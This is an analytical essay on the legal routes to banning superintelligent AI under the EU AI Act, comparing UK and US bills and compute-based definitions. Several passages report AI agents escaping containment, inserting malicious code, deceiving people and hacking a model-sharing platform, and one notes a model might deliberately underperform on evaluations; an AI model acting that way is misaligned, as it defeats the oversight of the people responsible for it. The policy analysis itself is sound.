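The proposal would easily meet one part of the first condition, since no existing prohibition covers a system merely because it is very capable. If the Commission accepts that the danger is real, the proposal would probably also meet the requirement about EU values and Charter rights, because a system that nobody could control might threaten democracy, equality and the right to life. But the Commission might object that the list is for "abusive" practices, since a developer could lose control of a system without abusing anyone.

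It is unclear whether superintelligence is a "new or emerging AI practice". Nobody has built one yet, but companies are working on more capable systems, and their work could count as emerging. However, building a system is not one of the three acts that Article 5 forbids. The campaigners could rewrite the proposal to forbid selling or using a superintelligence, which would fit Article 5 better, but developers could then legally build one.

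The second condition would be harder to meet, because the Commission could answer that the Act's duties on systemic risk already cover loss of control. It made a similar argument when respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration. It replied that the Act already classes such systems as high-risk and that it had no empirical evidence that this was insufficient, even though the rules for high-risk systems did not apply yet. By the same logic, advocates of a superintelligence ban would have to show, before a superintelligence existed, that the existing duties on developers fail.

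The malware proposal is another discouraging precedent. It concerned a dangerous kind of AI that could, for example, harm critical infrastructure, but the Commission found that other EU laws seemed to cover the risks. Two of the laws it cited are the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, and neither bans a type of AI.

The Commission treated sexual deepfakes differently. EU directives already dealt with child sexual abuse and violence against women, and the legislators acknowledged in the recitals of the 2026 amendment that the prohibited conduct might also break criminal law. The Commission nevertheless found a potential gap. It accepts in principle that other laws approach a problem from different angles and may not fully address the risks of an unacceptable practice, but it does not say why this helped the deepfake proposal and not the malware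 one. The evidence may explain the difference, since the incident database contained many deepfakes, while the malware proposal came from a single government. If so, a superintelligence ban could meet the second condition, but only with a record of incidents.

### Superintelligence and the available evidence

Malware was the only addition that any member state suggested in the first review, so a superintelligence proposal would have had no support from them. Governments have since become more concerned about advanced AI, though mostly in other forums. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that Finland, Norway and twenty other countries have backed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support, but monitoring is a much smaller step than prohibition.

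Campaigners could change the consultation evidence more easily. Fewer than a hundred respondents asked for any new prohibition in 2025, while tens of thousands of people signed the superintelligence statement within months. A modest effort could make superintelligence one of the most common proposals in the next consultation. This would not secure a ban, because the Commission tests proposals against its conditions and does not count votes. But the Commission might add superintelligence to its topics for monitoring, since it chose these from concerns that respondents had raised repeatedly.

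The incident database cannot contain a harm caused by a superintelligence, so on a strict reading the proposal fails here by definition. But it can contain incidents in which developers lost control of less capable systems, and these have become more frequent since the first review's cut-off date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people in the summer of 2026. It adds that she warned of more incidents like the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents. The same issue describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, two members of the Parliament and several researchers. The signatories write that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

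(The Future of Life Institute, which runs the campaign for a ban, publishes the newsletter. The incidents themselves come from reporting by other outlets and from statements by officials.)

In a new review, the Commission could not dismiss these events as hypothetical, though it might struggle to classify them. Its six categories covered Article 5, the two kinds of high-risk AI, the transparency rules, hypothetical incidents and everything outside the Act. No category covered the chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the rules on loss of control. An official using the same scheme would have to treat an escaped agent as a possible prohibited practice or put it in a category that nobody would examine further.

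The incidents are evidence that developers sometimes fail to contain the AI agents they have now, but the campaigners' case for banning superintelligence also depends on a prediction that more capable systems will be harder to control and that a failure would be catastrophic. That prediction may well be right, but it does not clearly fit within a review limited to actual or reasonably likely damage. The letter's signatories, who include Stuart Russell, ask for less than a ban. They call on the EU to enforce its existing rules for advanced models fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary, and to build the capacity to check what developers report.

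### The precautionary principle

The best reply to the Commission's demand for evidence of harm is the precautionary principle in EU law, which allows public authorities to act against a serious risk before science has settled how large it is. The American think tank AEI traces the principle in EU law to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and what is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and sees its influence in product safety law, environmental law and the AI Act. The argument is that if the EU can restrict a chemical on suspicion, it need not wait for a superintelligence to hurt someone before banning its development.

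Article 191 concerns environmental policy, but the EU courts have also applied the principle to health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), for example, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that resistance would spread from animals to people. The court held that authorities do not have to wait for conclusive proof, but that they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk.

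A precautionary measure still needs evidence, but experiments, expert assessments and near misses can all support it, even if nobody has been harmed. If the Commission set aside every incident that had caused no harm, it was wrong by this standard. A superintelligence ban would also have a better chance, because its advocates could cite the recent incidents and warnings from leading researchers. Whether this evidence is enough depends on how far one can extrapolate from today's agents to much more capable systems, and experts disagree about this.

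The principle helps less with the second condition, because precautionary measures must still be proportionate. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that the Act's approach aims to balance innovation against the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights, and that recital 26 refers to proportionality. Under that recital, the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems "can generate". Advocates of a ban can argue that "can generate" covers harm that has not happened yet, and that few risks could be more intense than human extinction. Opponents can reply that a ban is disproportionate as long as a milder measure, such as compulsory testing or a licence, might work.

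The campaigners' best answer is that mild measures are adequate only if regulators can correct them after they fail, which may be impossible with superintelligence. Their proposal is also milder than it sounds, because it includes conditions for lifting the ban. These conditions fit the precautionary principle quite well, since under the Commission's 2000 guidance on the principle, authorities should review precautionary measures as the science develops.

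Even if the argument succeeds, the Commission does not have to propose anything. The principle gives legislators a justification for acting early and the Commission a good reason to revise its method. The Commission could accept that superintelligence is a serious risk and still conclude that the rules for general-purpose models are the proportionate response.

### The review due in 2026

The European Commission said in its first report that the next assessment was due in 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published a second report or opened a consultation for one. Three of the bodies that advise it on the AI Act met in November, but its summaries of the meetings do not mention the review. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* records only that member states shared their experience of dealing with prohibited practices. The Commission may be working on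 the review in private, and since the first one was delayed, a few months of silence are weak evidence that it is not.

The European Commission has not announced whether the review will consider loss of control, but it is studying the subject elsewhere. Its *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes a discussion of the latest AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board covered the same topics two days later. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, held a special meeting on 9 October and discussed loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

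The AI Office has also requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, with questions the panel contributed to. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The replies could give the Commission much better evidence than the press summaries it used for the first review.

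All of this work is part of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could still use it in the yearly review, since Article 112 requires it to consider the findings of other relevant bodies and the AI Office is responsible for both tasks. For future reviews, however, the Commission has encouraged national authorities to look for "malicious and specific applications with a high potential for misuse". An accidental loss of control over a general-purpose system is neither malicious nor specific. The Commission also promised to monitor emerging risks and changes in technology, so the AI Office or its scientific panel could still raise the subject.

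## Passing an amendment: the procedure, the 2026 example and the legal basis

Even if a future review favoured a ban on superintelligence, the Commission could not add it to the list on its own. The list is in Article 5, which only the European Parliament and the Council can change, by passing a new law. They did so in 2026 to ban sexual deepfakes, and that law entered into force a little over six months after a group of members of the Parliament (MEPs) asked for a ban. A superintelligence ban could go through the same procedure, but it would lack several of the circumstances that made the deepfake ban quick, and its legal basis would be less secure.

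### Why the Commission can extend one list but not the other

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III by delegated act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* requires that the provider intend the system for one of the eight areas that Annex III already covers, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and that the system pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can stop it by objecting within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. If neither objects, the act enters into force without a vote.

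Article 97 of the AI Act lists every provision that gives the Commission such a power, including one that lets it adjust the thresholds for identifying the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 5 is not on the list. In its first yearly review, the Commission promised only to "consider" proposing an amendment if it found a need.

The difference follows from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows legislators to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. A high-risk label only adds duties, whereas a prohibition takes a product off the market and exposes its provider to the Act's highest fines, so the choice of what to forbid is very probably an essential element. Legislators could still write a superintelligence ban into Article 5 and let the Commission update a technical detail, such as a threshold for computing power.

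The high-risk list would be a poor substitute for the list of prohibited practices. It covers systems intended for particular uses, such as in schools or courts, and a superintelligence would be a general system. High-risk systems are also legal to sell.

### The ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws, including the AI Act and its 2026 amendment, go through what Article 294 TFEU calls the ordinary legislative procedure:

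1. The Commission proposes a law. With few exceptions, nobody else can.
2. The Parliament's committees work on the text, and the full Parliament votes on its position.
3. The member states agree on the Council's position. They need a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
4. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in "trilogues" to settle on a common text.
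5. The Parliament and the Council each approve that text.
6. The EU publishes the law in its Official Journal. It takes force twenty days later unless it sets another date.

If the negotiators fail, there can be a second reading and then a conciliation committee, but most laws pass at first reading.

The Commission keeps some control after making its proposal. Until the conciliation stage, the Council can amend the proposal against the Commission's will only unanimously. If the Commission opposed adding a superintelligence clause, a single government could therefore block it, however large the majority for it in the Parliament.

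### Ways to prompt a proposal

Under Article 225 TFEU, a majority of all MEPs, currently 361 of 720, can ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission may refuse, but it must give reasons. In 2019 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to answer such requests with a legislative act, subject to principles such as proportionality. The promise is political, and nobody can enforce it in court.

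The Parliament has shown it can find a majority of this size on AI. On 12 November 2026 it adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The article does not mention a ban on superintelligence, and some of the 405 members who voted in favour might well support a treaty in general terms but vote against a ban that bound only European companies.

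Citizens can also ask for a law through a European citizens' initiative, which needs a million signatures within a year, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. Giannetti (2026) explains in *European Commission registers citizens' initiative on ethics and integrity in political parties* that the Commission checks the formal requirements at registration and considers the merits only if the organisers reach a million signatures. One formal requirement is that the request must not fall manifestly outside the Commission's power to propose laws, so organisers of an initiative on superintelligence would have to think about the legal basis at the start.

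A successful initiative guarantees only a reply. EU Reporter's *European Citizens' Initiative* describes one that asked for a binding ban on conversion practices, which aim to change or suppress people's sexual orientation or gender identity. It collected 1,128,063 valid signatures, and the European Commission then had six months to announce what action it would take, "if any". No registered initiative appears to address superintelligence, although the Commission registered one on "sovereign AI governance" in October 2026.

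The quickest way is to skip the request and amend a bill already in progress. MEPs and governments may add provisions that the Commission never proposed, but the Parliament's rules exclude amendments that do not relate directly to the text they would change, and in *Eurotunnel* (1997) the Court of Justice accepted large changes to a tax proposal because they stayed within its original scope.

### How the sexual deepfake ban became law

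The omnibus that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 contained no new prohibition. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission called the changes "technical in nature" and gave this as its reason for not carrying out an impact assessment.

That winter, several thousand people, by Stieffatre's count in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*, used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexual images of real women and in some cases of children. On 15 January, MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) described a letter in which 57 MEPs, from the centre-right to the far left, urged the Commission to ban such applications under the AI Act. The letter had no legal force, and a formal request would have needed 361 MEPs.

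Spain made the same demand in January and could propose wording as a member of the Council. By early February it had the support of France, Ireland and Slovenia, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, reported that legal constraints might keep new prohibitions out of the bill. Belgium supported the aim but wanted the opinion of the Council's lawyers on including the ban. The legislators evidently overcame this doubt. In a recital of the EU's amending law, they argue that the ban serves the bill's official purpose because it clarifies the obligations of providers and deployers and so helps with "addressing implementation challenges".

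The wording changed considerably between the first proposals and the final text. Spain and France proposed to ban only systems *intended* to make such content. The Parliament's version, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, covered any system that could make it but exempted those with effective safeguards. The final text combines the two approaches. By 17 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Council and Parliament had also agreed to cover child abuse material and to word the bans narrowly enough to exclude harmless systems.

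| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 MEPs ask for a ban |
| 13 March | Governments agree on the Council's position, with a ban |
| 18 March | Two parliamentary committees vote |
| 26 March | The Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions; first trilogue |
| 28 April | Second trilogue |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal |
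| 16 June | The Parliament approves the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 24 July | Publication |
| 27 July | The law takes force |
| 2 December | The two prohibitions apply |

MEPs voted on the whole package, so neither of the Parliament's votes measures support for the ban alone. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* reports that the package also delayed the high-risk rules and widened exemptions for smaller companies. An MEP who supported the ban could have abstained in June because of those changes.

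### Objections to the haste

Finland opposed complicating the bill with additions such as new prohibited practices. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), it argues that they make the law less predictable and push its adoption closer to August, when companies needed to know which rules applied. Finland did not dispute that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Its worry about timing was reasonable, because the law entered into force only six days before the deadline. But the ban does not seem to have caused the delay; the hardest dispute in the final negotiations was about industrial machinery.

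EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, argues that legislators bypassed the yearly review, which existed for this purpose, and did not properly consult the people affected. It also warns that "any political majority" can now use the same shortcut to reopen settled safeguards.

The complaint about the review is only partly convincing. A review ends in a report. The Commission would then still have had to propose a law, and the Parliament and the Council would have had to pass it. The Commission was also months late with its first report. But the lack of consultation and of an impact assessment would matter much more for superintelligence, because experts disagree about what a superintelligence is and how to recognise one in development, while most people know what a fake nude photograph is. EDRi's warning also applies to the ban's supporters. If they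 added a superintelligence clause to an unrelated bill within a few months, a later majority could remove it in the same way.

### Could a superintelligence ban pass as quickly?

Some of the conditions are similar. The Grok scandal gave legislators a reason to act at once, and the escaped AI agents of summer 2026 have drawn comparable attention to loss of control. MEPs had already called for urgent action in a May committee debate about the security risks of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. In September, the Commission's president wanted to slow the most advanced models down, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The existing Act would also supply the fines and authorities, as it did for deepfakes.

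But the deepfake ban was added to a bill that had a deadline. Governments and companies badly wanted the high-risk rules postponed before 2 August, so negotiations had to be quick. That bill, the omnibus, is now law, and there is no known proposal to amend the AI Act that could include a superintelligence clause. The Commission's yearly review of the list could lead to a new proposal, but it would have no deadline like the one in August 2026 to speed it up.

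Hardly anyone objected to forbidding the conduct, and companies could also comply and still sell their image generators. A ban on developing superintelligence would forbid the product that several of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build. They would oppose it much more strongly, and governments that want a European AI industry would listen to them.

The Commission's attitude may be the largest obstacle. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. The Commission is unlikely to propose a ban if it sees no gap in the rules, and its opposition would trigger the unanimity requirement in the Council. Another serious incident could change its position, but without one, a superintelligence ban would probably take years.

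### Article 114 and the tobacco cases

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly?*, an article on EU digital finance law, notes that the treaties contain no specific power over digital matters. The EU mostly relies instead on Article 114 TFEU, which allows it to harmonise national laws to establish the internal market or make it work better. The AI Act is based on Article 114 and on Article 16, which covers data protection and supports some of the rules on police use of AI. The 2026 amendment, including the deepfake ban, is based on Article 114 alone.

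The Court of Justice set limits on this power in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98) in 2000. A directive had banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the EU, and Germany asked the Court to annul it. The Court held that a measure based on Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve how the market works, by removing likely obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. The article does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market, and differences between national laws are not enough by themselves to justify a measure.

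Much of the advertising ban failed this test. Forbidding tobacco advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did not help trade in those products across borders. The Court annulled the whole directive, though it indicated that a narrower ban, for example on advertising in magazines, would be possible. Weatherill notes in *Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* that this was the first time the Court had found the legislature exceeding its power to harmonise, and regards the later case law as a "drafting guide" for staying within that power.

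A ban can still pass the test. *Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004) concerned the EU's ban on selling snus, a moist oral tobacco, everywhere except Sweden. Some member states had already banned snus on their own, and the Court accepted that such differing laws were likely to obstruct trade. It also held that a measure under Article 114 may prohibit a product outright, either temporarily or permanently. This helps the superintelligence campaigners, whose ban would last only until certain conditions were met. If a measure has a real link to the market, a non-commercial aim such as public health can be the decisive reason for it.

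Since 2000, the Court of Justice of the EU has rarely ruled against the legislature. In *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), it upheld a directive that banned flavoured cigarettes, including menthol. *Breaking Through the Foul and Ugly Mists of Vapours*, an article on tobacco regulation, calls the Court's approach "rather lenient". Scholars have more doubts about Article 114. Engel (2025), in *Licence to Regulate*, describes it as the default choice for digital laws, but a disputed one. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, doubt that it supports the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as the Commission enforces it.

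### Selling a superintelligence and developing one

A ban on *selling* a superintelligence in the EU would resemble the ban on snus. Its legal basis would be weakest on the requirement that national laws diverge, because no member state is known to have banned superintelligence. The Court also accepts future divergence if it is likely, and a ban in one or two countries would help to show that it is. National campaigns could therefore strengthen the EU's power to act even if they succeeded in only a few countries.

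An amendment to the AI Act might also face a less strict legal test than a new law. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court upheld an EU ban on civilian possession of certain semi-automatic weapons, which legislators had added to an older firearms directive after terrorist attacks. It reasoned that legislators must be able to adapt harmonised rules to new circumstances, and it judged the amendment together with the law it amended. The AI Act harmonises rules for AI, so advocates could present a superintelligence ban as an adaptation to technical progress.

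A ban on *development* is harder to justify. A model that a company trains and keeps in its own laboratory does not cross a border or compete with anyone's product. Stopping the training does not obviously make trade in AI easier, so a court could compare the ban to the one on ashtray advertisements.

The best precedent for advocates is another tobacco case, *British American Tobacco* (2002). The EU had limited the tar in cigarettes, including those made in the EU only for export. The manufacturers argued that exports had nothing to do with the internal market. The Court upheld the rule because smugglers could bring the cigarettes back and undermine the limit on those sold in the EU. The EU can therefore use Article 114 to regulate production if this protects a rule about the internal market.

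Legislators could use the same reasoning for superintelligence. A ban on sales would achieve little if a company could legally build the system and then sell the system's output, such as software or drug designs, without offering the system itself. Somebody might also steal the model, or it might escape. On this view, the ban on development would stop companies from evading the ban on sales.

Opponents could answer that the campaigners' real purpose is to stop development, and that the ban on sales is secondary. Campaigners think a superintelligence would be dangerous even if nobody ever sold it. The argument about evasion also depends on how likely evasion is. The EU knew about cigarette smuggling from experience, but it would have to predict how a company might exploit a superintelligence or lose control of one.

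Whether a ban survived in court would therefore depend heavily on its drafting. Agence Europe reported that when governments doubted the legal basis of the European Media Freedom Act, the Council's lawyers accepted Article 114 on condition that the text specify how certain provisions would improve the market. A superintelligence ban would need similar explanations in its recitals. It would have a reasonable chance in court if it prohibited sales and internal use, and development as a step towards them. If it prohibited development alone, solely because that might end in catastrophe, it would be at serious risk of annulment.

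If Article 114 were not enough, the EU could use Article 352 TFEU, which lets it pursue the treaties' objectives where the treaties provide no specific power. Article 352 requires unanimity in the Council and the Parliament's consent, so any government could block the ban. Whichever legal basis it used, the EU would still face separate limits on acting in national security.

### Proportionality and freedom of research

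A ban with a sound legal basis must also be proportionate. In areas that call for political and scientific judgement, the Court gives legislators wide discretion and intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In *Swedish Match* it accepted that keeping a new and addictive product off the market would prevent harm more effectively than limiting harmful ingredients or putting warnings on the packet. The science was disputed at the time, but legislators did not have to wait for it to be settled.

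Legislators do need evidence, though. In the firearms case, the Court excused the lack of a formal impact assessment because the legislators had enough other information. Anyone trying to rush a superintelligence ban through in six months would have to make sure legislators had enough information too, since developers would challenge the ban. A government can ask the Court to annul a law within two months of its publication, and a company can challenge it later in a national court, as Swedish Match did in Britain.

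A ban on developing superintelligence would also restrict fundamental rights. Article 13 of the Charter protects scientific research, and Article 52 permits limits on it only if they are set out in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. In a footnote to its omnibus proposal, the Commission acknowledged that the AI Act restricts both freedom of research and the freedom to conduct a business. But when the legislators justified the deepfake ban in the amending law's recitals, they mentioned only business and freedom of expression. They had less reason to discuss research, because that ban leaves developers free to build the underlying capability.

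Legislators who wanted to forbid the capability itself would have good arguments. The Charter also protects the right to life, and it prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so freedom of research has never included everything scientists could do. A ban on one kind of system would also leave most AI research legal. Restricting the surrounding science would be more serious. The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit research into better algorithms, which could prevent academics from investigating or publishing ideas with many harmless uses.

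It is unclear how much protection Article 13 gives commercial laboratories. The Court's leading judgment on it, *Commission v Hungary* (2020), concerned a law that restricted foreign universities. A company could still rely on its freedom to conduct a business, but the Court allows legislators more room to limit that freedom. A university group barred from studying a class of algorithms might therefore have a stronger case against the ban than the company closest to building a superintelligence.

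## Defining the systems to be forbidden

A legislator with a secure legal basis for a ban would still have to define the systems it covers. Companies need to know in advance whether a project is legal, and authorities need a rule they can apply before a dangerous system is finished. Two bills from September 2026, one British and one American, are the most detailed attempts at a definition so far. They define superintelligence differently, and both also forbid some of the steps that might lead to it.

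### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping. Private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes, and the government does not support this one.

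ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. It is an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quote a nearly identical definition from the bill as introduced.

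Nothing in this definition refers to human intelligence. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it could not threaten the state, while a less gifted system that could paralyse the police might be illegal. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army. The bill therefore regulates three kinds of "precursor" as well:

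- **Resources** are measurable inputs to AI development. The minister must list computing power as one, and the largest suppliers would have to record who uses theirs. The draft sets no numerical limit.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The minister must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
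- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The minister must list automated AI research and development.

The main offence is to develop a superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Deploying or operating one is a separate offence, and so is working on an accelerant. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A convicting court would normally have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware used to build it.

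"Facilitate" gives the bill a much wider reach than its definition suggests, because it includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into networks on its own, to help clients find their weak points. Its engineers could face the same maximum sentence as someone trying to build superintelligence, and the bill expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. This is hard to reconcile with the distinction ControlAI itself draws in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* between superintelligence, which it wants countries to ban, and its precursors, which often have other uses.

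### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, before it had a bill number. They have since introduced it, in September according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which links to the Senate version, S. 5493.

The bill defines superintelligence in two alternative ways, and its sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition between announcing the bill and unveiling it. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that definition covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. This would also have banned human-level artificial general intelligence. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call,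 2026) reports that by 23 September a system had to exceed human cognition.

The second definition resembles the British one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, paraphrases it as covering any system capable enough "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The sponsors' summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

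The summary also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The sexual deepfake ban's phrase about significant technical modification serves the same purpose. Without such a phrase, a company could escape either law by shipping a system with one component switched off.

The US bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, and Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

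- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside the company that made it. The bill would separately pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

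### The two bills beside Article 5

| | Article 5 of the AI Act | UK bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Ten practices, most of them defined by purpose or effect | Systems able to defeat the state's authorities; work on precursors | Systems that exceed human cognition or could disempower humanity; systems with a precursor trait |
| Forbidden acts | Placing on the market, putting into service, using | Developing, facilitating development, deploying, operating | Developing, possessing, funding, deploying |
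| State of mind | No general requirement of intent | Intention; recklessness is enough for development | Recklessness is enough for criminal penalties |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Life imprisonment; £18 million or 10% of turnover for companies | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

Both bills apply at an earlier stage than Article 5, because they forbid making the system, whether or not anybody sells or uses it. The UK draft also lacks the AI Act's exemptions for research and national security. It is no defence that the work was a by-product of research for other purposes, and the draft binds the Crown, so it would apply to the British army and intelligence services.

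The UK draft leaves much of the detail to a minister, who could add new precursor skills with Parliament's approval. Since improving a listed skill can be a crime, adding one would in effect extend the ban. The EU's limits on delegated acts would make this power hard to copy, so an EU version would probably have to name the forbidden skills in the Act itself.

The US bill also combines its conditions differently from Article 5. Any one of the traits it lists makes a system illegal, so adding a trait widens the ban, whereas adding a condition to an entry in Article 5 narrows it.

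### Performance relative to humans

The campaigners' own idea of superintelligence is a comparison with people, and a clause could simply adopt it. Such a clause would describe the thing they fear and would not depend on how engineers build it. Written in the style of a statute, it might look like this:

> **Illustration A.** No person may develop, place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that performs better than human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

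An authority would first have to decide which tasks count. Mathematics and programming are easy to score, but many work tasks, such as calming an angry customer or judging whether a colleague can do a job, are not. It would also have to decide which humans to compare the system with. A system might outperform any individual scientist but not a well-run team, or an expert working alone but not one who uses AI.

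The phrase "nearly all" would cause the most trouble in court. AI systems have uneven abilities, so a developer's lawyers could probably find a set of tasks at which people still do better. Lowering the standard to "a broad range of tasks" would remove that argument, but an authority could plausibly apply the clause to models that millions of people already use. Legislators would have to fix a percentage and a list of tests, and developers could train their systems to score just below the limit.

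Other drafters have added conditions about behaviour. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation, according to the summary on Congress Docket. Sobel and ControlAI also proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a British cyber security bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. These added conditions exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions, and they give developers more conditions to dispute.

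A more serious difficulty is that an authority can measure a system's performance only once the system exists, and by then the developer has done what the clause forbids. The developer may not have intended this, since developers cannot predict exactly how capable a model will be before they train it. The test result could also be misleading, because a system that recognised it was being evaluated could deliberately do badly.

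The clause would clearly have failed if a developer's own staff were alarmed by a system's abilities while its lawyers were still pointing to tasks that people did better. A large gap between a system's test scores and its results in real work would be an earlier warning sign.

### Training compute

A limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids most of these disputes. Developers have to plan training compute in advance because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. An authority can therefore apply the limit before training begins, without relying on a test that the model might fool.

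The AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption places extra duties on the provider but does not make the model illegal.

Engineers estimate the compute with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

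Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25

The result is 2.7 times the Act's threshold. The developer could stay below it by using a third as many tokens, which would reduce the total to 9 × 10^24.

Companies already sell models that have crossed the 10^25 line, and none of these is a superintelligence in the sense of the campaigners' definition. Crossing the line therefore cannot prove that a model is superintelligent. If legislators moved this number into Article 5, they would ban a range of ordinary chatbots and coding assistants on the day the amendment applied. A higher number would spare them:

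> **Illustration B.** No person may train an AI model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, counting every stage of its training.

The model in the example would need about 37 times as much compute to reach this limit of 10^27. The limit is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, which depends on methods that researchers have not invented yet. A developer might pass the limit and have only a somewhat better chatbot, or build something far more dangerous with a tenth of that compute.

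Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 after four years, which is below the Act's present threshold, and would have the same abilities. A limit of 10^27 operations would by then permit models as capable as those that take 1.6 × 10^28 today.

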